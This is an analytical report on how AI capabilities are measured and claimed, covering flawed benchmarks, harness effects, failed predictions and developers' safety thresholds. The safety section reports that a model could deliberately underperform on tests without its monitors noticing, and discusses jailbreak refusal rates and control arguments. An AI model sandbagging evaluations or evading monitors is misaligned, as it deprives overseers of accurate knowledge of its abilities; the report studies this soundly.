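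The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source programs. A model receives a program and a description of the bug, and its repair must pass a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs.

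That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. (The share of faulty tests among the other 362 problems may well be lower, since OpenAI examined the problems most likely to have faults.) So the scores were too high in some places and too low in others, and adding or subtracting a few points won't correct them. A pass on a faulty problem may even be suspicious. If the test rejects every repair that doesn't use a certain function name, and the description never mentions that name, a model that uses it has quite possibly seen the original repair.

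A grader can also make a model seem to get worse. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which GPT-4 appeared to do worse on a coding task after an update. Only the formatting of its code had changed, and the grader couldn't process the new format.

Other successes are real but narrower than they look. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* reports an experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell with letter puzzles. When asked how *ijkl* should change if *abcd* becomes *abce*, people and language models both say *ijkm*. Lewis and Mitchell then used altered alphabets, such as one in which *b* and *u* swap places. In that alphabet *b* comes after *t*, so *qrst* should become *qrsb*. People still did well, but the scores of all the GPT models tested fell.

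The results on the altered puzzles are good evidence that those models lacked a general grasp of "replace the last letter with the next one", which the ordinary puzzles alone might have suggested they had. They are weaker evidence that the models hadn't learned the rule at all, because a model could have learned it and still get the order of the letters wrong in an unfamiliar alphabet. These were also GPT models from several years ago, so the result shows more about testing than about what current models can do.

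A model that passes a hard test may still fail an easy one. People tend to assume otherwise, which is usually reasonable with a human. IBM's *Large(r) language models* describes a study in *Nature* that compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, Llama and BLOOM. The newer, larger models had improved mainly on tasks that people rated as difficult, and were still far from perfect on ones that people found easy. The study found no level of difficulty at which anyone could trust the models to make no mistakes. At least for these models, evaluators had to test easy tasks separately.

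### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which seemed to show a firm limit on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Because models might have seen the answers to the usual benchmarks, the researchers instead used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder.

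- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row that has one empty space. It takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
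- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

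Each model had 25 tries at each level of difficulty. Zero successes in 25 independent tries puts the success rate below about 11%, so a row of zeros on a graph doesn't show that a model could never solve the puzzle, even with the same prompt.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection is that Shojaee and colleagues scored models as failing when they didn't solve some River Crossing puzzles that were impossible. The boat held three people, and with a boat that size the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

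Lawsen's second objection is that the Tower of Hanoi answers become extremely long. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. Someone who repeated the experiment also saw a model write that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right.

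This shows that a model can fail to list the moves and still supply the method. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model might reproduce from its training data. Lawsen also admits to running too few trials for firm statistics.

The token limit can't explain most of the collapse either. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, though the limit left room for twelve. Lawsen thinks the models stopped on their own before reaching the limit, which would fit the finding that they wrote less as the puzzles got harder, but one quoted message doesn't show how often this happened. In Checker Jumping, a shortage of tokens can't be the reason for failure, because even twenty checkers need only 120 moves, or about 1,200 tokens if a move takes as many tokens as in Tower of Hanoi.

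Small errors may explain part of a model's failure on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a perfect answer is 0.999^T, where T is the number of tokens. That chance is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and 0.6% for nine. On a graph, these scores would look like a collapse, even though the model used the same method throughout. Lawsen cites this formula as a bad argument for a fundamental limit, since models can detect and correct mistakes.

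The experiment shows that several reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools and writing out every move, became unreliable on long puzzles well before they reached their output limits, and wrote less when the puzzles got harder. Nothing in the reply refutes this. But the experiment doesn't support the unconditional claim that such models can't plan or reason.

### One model, two scores

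Lawsen changed what the models had to produce by asking for a program. Changing the harness can matter as much. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%.

On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for the new GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web replied with the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

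The headline is partly right. Astra needed that harness to get 99.9%, but the harness can't score anything without a model, so each score measures a model and a harness together. For comparing Astra with its rivals, the 62.7% it got with the Standard harness is probably the better figure, because that harness is the same for every company's model and the foundation itself treats the score as like for like. The 99.9% score is the one to use for judging what people can get Astra to do.

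Harding and Sharadin would question even the first use. They argue that identical conditions can be unfair, because a prompt or harness may suit one model better than another, and that testers should find the best conditions for each. But they also say that when the software around a model is complex enough, it makes sense to count the two together as a new model. A harness that helps a model keep track of a long game seems more like giving Kevin better light than like hiring a second expert. If the harness also contained hints about the rules, we would learn much less about Astra from the score.

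### Old failures and new models

Test results also go out of date. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers trying to resist hype often went too far and described language models as weaker than they were. One example is a 2017 result from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool the best reading-comprehension systems. One system's score dropped from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but papers were still citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

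Bowman looked at ten papers that analysed language models, all from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model with a similar design got 96%. Someone who read the latest research would have compared the newest models' successes with the failures of models nearly three years older.

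Some tests also exaggerate failure by design. To build an adversarial test set, people look for questions that a particular model gets wrong and keep only those. If the model makes any mistakes, they can build a set on which it scores zero. Bowman points out that people could do the same to a careful human, because even experts sometimes disagree with the majority on many language questions. Such a set can help researchers find weaknesses, but a score of zero on it doesn't measure the model's ability.

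Bowman therefore proposed that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. Someone who cites *The Illusion of Thinking* in late 2026 should mention that it tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are far behind today's best. The puzzles weren't chosen to trick those models, which counts in the paper's favour.

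Bowman worried that if a company can see its system works, it will have little reason to believe researchers who insist it doesn't, and may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased.

Bowman explains in a footnote that the rule deliberately covers only failures. Developers try to keep a model's successes in the next version and fix its failures, so an old success is usually a better guide to a new model than an old failure. This assumes the success was genuine. If a model passed because it had memorised the answers, its successor may pass for the same reason.

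## How past claims about what models can and cannot do have fared

Bowman complained about researchers who cite old failures as if nothing had changed. Some people have gone further and predicted what models would never do, while others have predicted what models would do by a certain date. Many of these predictions are now old enough to check. Their exact wording matters because people who collect failed predictions often state them more broadly than the original.

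### Meaning and sums

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the text itself, meaning as the relation between the text and what someone wants to communicate with it, and a language model as any system trained only to predict strings.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it can cut the cable and pose as that islander to the woman on the other island. It manages small talk, and when she describes a coconut catapult, it gets away with replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because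 it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it continued with seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

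The claim about sums was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had reported that GPT-3 got about 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt, and 100% with some worked examples. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so it met their definition of a pure language model.

Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is different, because no score can settle it. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without example translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This position is consistent, but it means that even perfect translation wouldn't have to count against their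 claim.

Bender and Koller (2020) predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Biever (2023) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, and correctly identified the bots only 60% of the time. Two minutes is short, though, and anyone can ask for a more sensitive test after a model passes one.

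The argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from Java programs with tests of their inputs and outputs. Large 4 has a network for images, and Mistral trained it partly by reinforcement learning. So it isn't a language model in their sense, and their conclusion doesn't apply to it.

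### What text leaves out

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there were things a model could never learn from text, such as the fact that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and said that even a "GPT 5000" was "never gonna learn about this".

GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). But Aschenbrenner says LeCun predicted that no such model could reason about physical interactions, which is a much broader claim than the one LeCun made about the table.

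LeCun's mistake was to assume that a model can learn only what some text spells out. Stories in which someone bumps a table and spills the coffee contain information about how tables and cups move, even if they never state a rule. Physics textbooks do state it, usually for a box on a truck. The box moves with the truck as long as

a ≤ μg

where a is the truck's acceleration, μ measures the friction between the surfaces and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.3, the box starts to slide at about 3 metres per second squared.

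A correct answer to LeCun's question is now weak evidence of a model's ability, because the transcript is online and contains the answer, so the model may have seen it in training. It would be better to ask about a mug on a tray on a trolley, and then ask what happens if someone jerks the trolley.

LeCun wasn't dismissing prediction as a way to learn. In the same interview he called arguments about whether it is "just statistics" pointless, and said he had no doubt that machines would eventually outdo humans in every domain. His objection is to learning from text alone. He later supported it with a calculation that Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte per second:

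16,000 × 3,600 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^13 bytes

LeCun estimates that models learn from about 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and that a child takes in as much visual data in four years. He concludes that human-level intelligence from text alone is "never going to happen". His arithmetic is correct, but he counts raw data, and most of what the eye sends is nearly the same from one moment to the next. People who are blind from birth also reach human-level intelligence without visual data, though they still have touch and hearing.

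In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the *New York Times* in March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that machine-learning systems describe and predict but don't explain, so their predictions will always be superficial and dubious. For example, they thought such a system might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him.

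ChatGPT users soon reported that it understood the sentence correctly. That isn't strong evidence either, because Chomsky had used the sentence in his books since the 1980s and linguists had often discussed it. A better counterexample is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its predictions aren't dubious. Someone could still call them superficial because AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does, but the lack of an explanation doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

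In May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that language models don't understand the physical world, lack persistent memory, "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" and can't plan hierarchically. Whether they understand the physical world depends on what "understand" means. The network on its own does lack persistent memory, but software can save notes for it. The claim about reasoning covers every reasonable definition, so a single reasonable definition that a model meets is enough to refute it. The claim about planning is mostly about performance, and people can test it.

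### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made claims about planning that were easier to check, because the group also built the test. In its Blocksworld problems, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another, and a program checks whether the plan works. The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks each. In a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers replaced the action names with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". A conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily.

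*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) argued that language models that generate one token at a time can't plan by themselves. It cited their poor scores on planning problems and the fact that they spend the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem is. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore thought the models were retrieving similar-looking plans instead of working them out.

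That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Kambhampati's group tested it within days and published the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | under 5% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 63% | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

On larger problems, which needed 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview's score fell to 24%. Having more moves to get wrong explains only part of the fall. If a typical small problem takes eight moves and the model is equally likely to go wrong at each one, a 98% success rate on eight moves implies about 93% on thirty. So o1-preview must also have made more mistakes per move on the larger problems. When given problems with no solution, it correctly identified only 27% as impossible and produced a full, useless plan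 for 54%.

Later models have narrowed the gap further. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared three of these models with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered all three models' performance, but by less than it had for earlier models.

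Kambhampati's group classifies o1 as a new kind of system, a large reasoning model, so it can still say it was right that ordinary language models can't plan. But o1 also generates one token at a time, so generating text this way can't have been what prevented planning. o1 plans better because of its extra training and long chain of thought. The group's scores for GPT-4 were accurate and are still useful for measuring how much changed.

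### Radiologists and general intelligence

Enthusiasts have made equally categorical claims. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He reasoned that a network could learn from far more scans than any doctor could ever see.

American hospitals took no notice, and by 2025 they were offering a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Networks match specialists at spotting some conditions in some kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans to take and discuss the results with other doctors, so doing one of their tasks well isn't enough to do their job.

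Some people predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2025. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus recalls Elon Musk's guess that by the end of 2025 "we'll have AI that is smarter than any one ...". Three months after that deadline, no leading model could score above 0.5% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which people can solve. Musk's forecast was clearly wrong, but it usefully included a date, so people could check it.

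Claims made in 2026 are harder to judge because they are about the present. Chen, Belkin and colleagues say AI already has human-level intelligence. In September, after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, some people said AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that, and the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed it, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. Both sides can accept every score and still disagree, because AGI has no agreed definition. A claim that Astra could do a particular accountant's job for a month would be much easier to settle.

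### What forecasters missed

In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics that began with 50 problems. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

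The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch published a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. This was part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of 2025 would have scored only about 9% (5%/0.58) on the rest.

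Few people expected AI to solve such hard math problems so soon. In November 2024, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, saw some of the hardest problems in the first version of FrontierMath and thought AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. Less than two years later, a model had solved nearly all of Tier 4, a set of problems that Epoch added later and designed to be harder.

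Professional forecasters have also underestimated how quickly models would improve. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

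In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding, since it requires AI to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

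The 2050 date may also be too late, but the forecasters' earlier errors don't establish that. The forecasters underestimated progress on test scores, whereas Hinton and Musk were too optimistic about what AI would do outside tests. A model can saturate a mathematics benchmark years before it can replace a mathematician, so people may expect the benchmark result too late and the replacement too early.

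### Claims that are still open

LeCun has not given up his main claim. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that models which predict one token after another are not the way to superhuman intelligence. In April 2026, Brown University reported that he sees language models as "essentially a dead end", which is Brown's phrase rather than his. He thinks a system needs a world model, which predicts the results of actions the system might take, and that the system should learn this model from video, sound and other data besides text.

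No result so far refutes LeCun's claim. It is about the route to human-level intelligence, so even impressive success at mathematics doesn't settle it. But the claim may become impossible to test. If a system built around a language model reached that level after training on images and millions of practice tasks, LeCun could say that it was no longer a language model.

Marcus has made a similar diagnosis since 2019. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he wrote in early 2023 that the lack of world models was "the central flaw in large language models". He also complained that LeCun, who had once accused him of fighting a rearguard battle, was now making the same points without crediting him. Marcus's evidence for the flaw included simple word problems that ChatGPT got wrong. Models now do far harder mathematics, so those failures no longer support his claim, though he could be right about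 the flaw for other reasons.

In late 2024 Marcus also agreed to a more definite test, a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including understanding a new film as well as a person does and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. These odds favour Marcus unless the chance of at least eight successes is above 10/11, or about 91%. Accepting the bet therefore doesn't show that he is very sceptical, but judges will eventually decide who was right.

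### Which reasons held up

The claims are based on five kinds of support: a description of how models work or learn, the failures of current models, their successes, a theorem, and an extrapolation from past progress. Only one, from Chen and colleagues, is based on current successes, and people still dispute it.

| Date | Claim (exact words in quotation marks) | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
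| 2016 | Hinton: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | Extrapolation | Wrong about the job, partly right about reading scans |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: a system trained only on form has "no way to learn meaning" | Mechanism | Scores can't settle it |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" | Mechanism, GPT-2's failures | False |
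| 2022 | LeCun, to Lex Fridman Podcast: a model trained on text is "never gonna learn" that an object moves with a pushed table | Mechanism | False |
| 2022 | Median expert in the forecasting tournament: AI wins olympiad gold in 2030 | Extrapolation | Five years too late |
| 2023 | Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull: predictions will always be superficial and dubious | Mechanism | "Dubious" is false, "superficial" is disputed |
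| 2023 | Merrill and Sabharwal: one pass of a transformer with limited precision solves only problems in TC0 | Theorem | Stands, but doesn't cover a scratchpad |
| 2024 | Kambhampati and colleagues: language models can't plan by themselves | Mechanism, failures | False of short plans if o1 counts as a language model |
| 2024 | LeCun, quoted by PYMNTS: models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition" | Mechanism | Very hard to defend |
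| 2024 | Musk, quoted by Marcus: AI "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025 | Extrapolation | False |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues: AI already has human-level intelligence | Current successes | Disputed |
| 2026 | LeCun, as summarised by Brown University: language models are a dead end | Mechanism | Open |

Theorems have held up better than other claims about what models can and cannot do. Later work has often got around a proved limit by changing the conditions, but it hasn't shown the theorem to be false. People go wrong when they claim more than the proof supports. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits that still hold for networks with a single layer of trained units. They also guessed that extending such networks to many layers would probably be sterile, which turned out to be badly wrong.

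Descriptions of how models work were least reliable when people used them to argue that a model could not do a task. Each description was roughly true but left out what a model with that mechanism could learn through training. The claims based on mechanism that still stand are mostly about meaning or explanation, which tests can't check, or about the distant future.

Reports of what the models of the time couldn't do were reliable, but they were a poor basis for predicting that no model of the same kind would ever succeed. For example, GPT-2 couldn't add three and five, and GPT-4 was bad at Blocksworld.

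Extrapolations varied most in accuracy. OpenAI says it accurately predicted GPT-4's loss by extending a curve measured on much smaller models. Hinton had no such curve for his forecast about networks doing a radiologist's whole job, nor did Musk for his about AI becoming smarter than any human.

### The claims nobody collects

A list like this can't show how often sceptics are wrong, because people remember striking mistakes better than claims that held up. Suppose sceptics make 1,000 claims and 900 of them hold up. If people write down half of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, the list will have 50 failures and 9 successes, and sceptics will seem to be wrong about 85% of the time when the true figure is 10%.

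Some past predictions were correct. In December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus predicted that it would still make things up and wouldn't be a general intelligence. He was right about both, but few people mention it because nothing surprising happened. The same bias works against enthusiasts when critics choose the examples. In his article on ChatGPT's third anniversary, Marcus collects failed promises about AGI and productivity, and someone who read only that article wouldn't learn how badly forecasters had underestimated the mathematics scores.

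A claim with a deadline, such as "AI will do this by 2025," is settled when 2025 ends. A claim that no model will ever do something can be proven wrong at any time but never proven right. A collection of "never" claims can therefore only gain failures over time, even if most of the claims are true.

Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions before anyone knew the answers and then counted all of them. This is fairer than picking out embarrassing quotations afterwards, and their evidence that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress deserves more weight than any number of those. But it covers only questions with measurable answers, so it is a better guide to results on the next mathematics test than to the future of radiology.

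## How developers word capability claims in safety decisions

A company has to decide whether to release a finished model, and with what safeguards, while nobody is sure what the model can do. People who forecast benchmark scores can wait to find out whether they were right, but a company worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon might not get conclusive evidence until there is an attack.

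The largest AI companies set capability thresholds, which describe in advance the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is to find flaws of every severity that defenders don't yet know about, in many well-protected and important systems, and write working attacks that use them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Nobody can check this definition with a single test, partly because people can disagree about how many systems count as "many".

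### The inability argument

The simplest way to argue that a model is safe is to claim that it can't do the harmful thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument, and set out what a developer has to establish:

- A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has listed ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them.
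- The team has designed "proxy tasks" that a model would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of these plans.
- The model fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on them.
- That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model won't gain the ability while it is in use.
- The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding such plans.

Testers need proxy tasks because they can't ask a model to help with a real attack. A proxy shouldn't be harder than the attack it stands in for, because a model could fail the proxy and still help with the attack. For example, a model that can't design a new virus from scratch might still help an attacker use an existing one.

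Clymer and colleagues think the last premise could be hard to justify, because attackers may build a better harness than the red team did. The premise about training has also become harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that Astra hides abilities on its own initiative. But when such a model fails a proxy task, the developer now also has to rule out that it failed on purpose.

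*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first, but that developers would have to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm as models crossed the thresholds. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. The shop that used a separate program to cap refunds at $50 was relying on one.

### "Cannot rule out"

A developer may be unable to show either that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks it. The developer then usually says that it "cannot rule out" the capability. This is a very weak description of the model, since it fits a 2% chance as well as a 90% chance. The phrase matters because companies' rule is to apply the safeguards unless they can rule the capability out.

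Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections it calls ASL-3 because its evaluations couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons (Anthropic's *System card* (2025)). That December, OpenAI applied the rule to models it hadn't finished. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google uses similar wording in the safety assessment for its latest model, where it can't rule out various thresholds.

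Developers also write that they are "treating" a model as having a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this wording for the High thresholds in cybersecurity and biology. This lets the company commit to the safeguards without claiming that the model has the capabilities.

### Astra, from August to November

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day, without giving any scores. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to interrupt risky actions during training and testing.

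Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, based on three main pieces of evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. This was the weakest evidence, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Finally, experts tried Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer.

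The last result is close to what the threshold describes. But the definition requires "many" systems and OpenAI's examples cover only a few, so the company still had to judge whether Astra met it. OpenAI tested Astra with the access that approved security testers get, so the claim is about what the model can do for someone with that access. Most customers would use a more restricted version.

Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was safe because it couldn't carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the plan to restrict the most advanced features to a small group of testers. For everyone else, OpenAI's safety argument depends on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If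 each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one prompt past the model. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that look for misuse and stricter rules for suspicious accounts.

Later releases show that a model can be rated Critical and still fail against the best defences. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The same month, OpenAI rated two more models Critical in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). On a test with recent Chrome flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó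 su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). Yet no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

### One threshold reached and the next not

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* says that under the current definition, a model reaches CB-2 only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

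In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. The CB-1 claim is a precaution, and if it is wrong, Anthropic has added safeguards it didn't need. But the CB-2 claim is that the model lacks a capability, so an error there would make the model more dangerous than its safeguards were designed for.

Anthropic supports the second claim mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests. Opus 5.5 also hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limit how far it can replace scarce experts. This is reasonable evidence, since a model that keeps making an expert's work worse at a crucial step can't replace the expert. But if Anthropic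 was wrong about Mythos 5.1, for example because a better harness would have removed the weaknesses, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason.

Anthropic worded its cyber finding more cautiously, writing that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop new offensive capabilities. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked for evidence of that ability.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

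Most tests of whether models help with biology use written questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested people doing laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

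Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The only instruction they received was safety training and a short course on using language models, which they took before the groups were chosen. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that carried a fluorescent protein. Of the 77 people who could use models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

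The trial is too small to show that language models can't help novices do dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group finished that the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that if models really did raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have only a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

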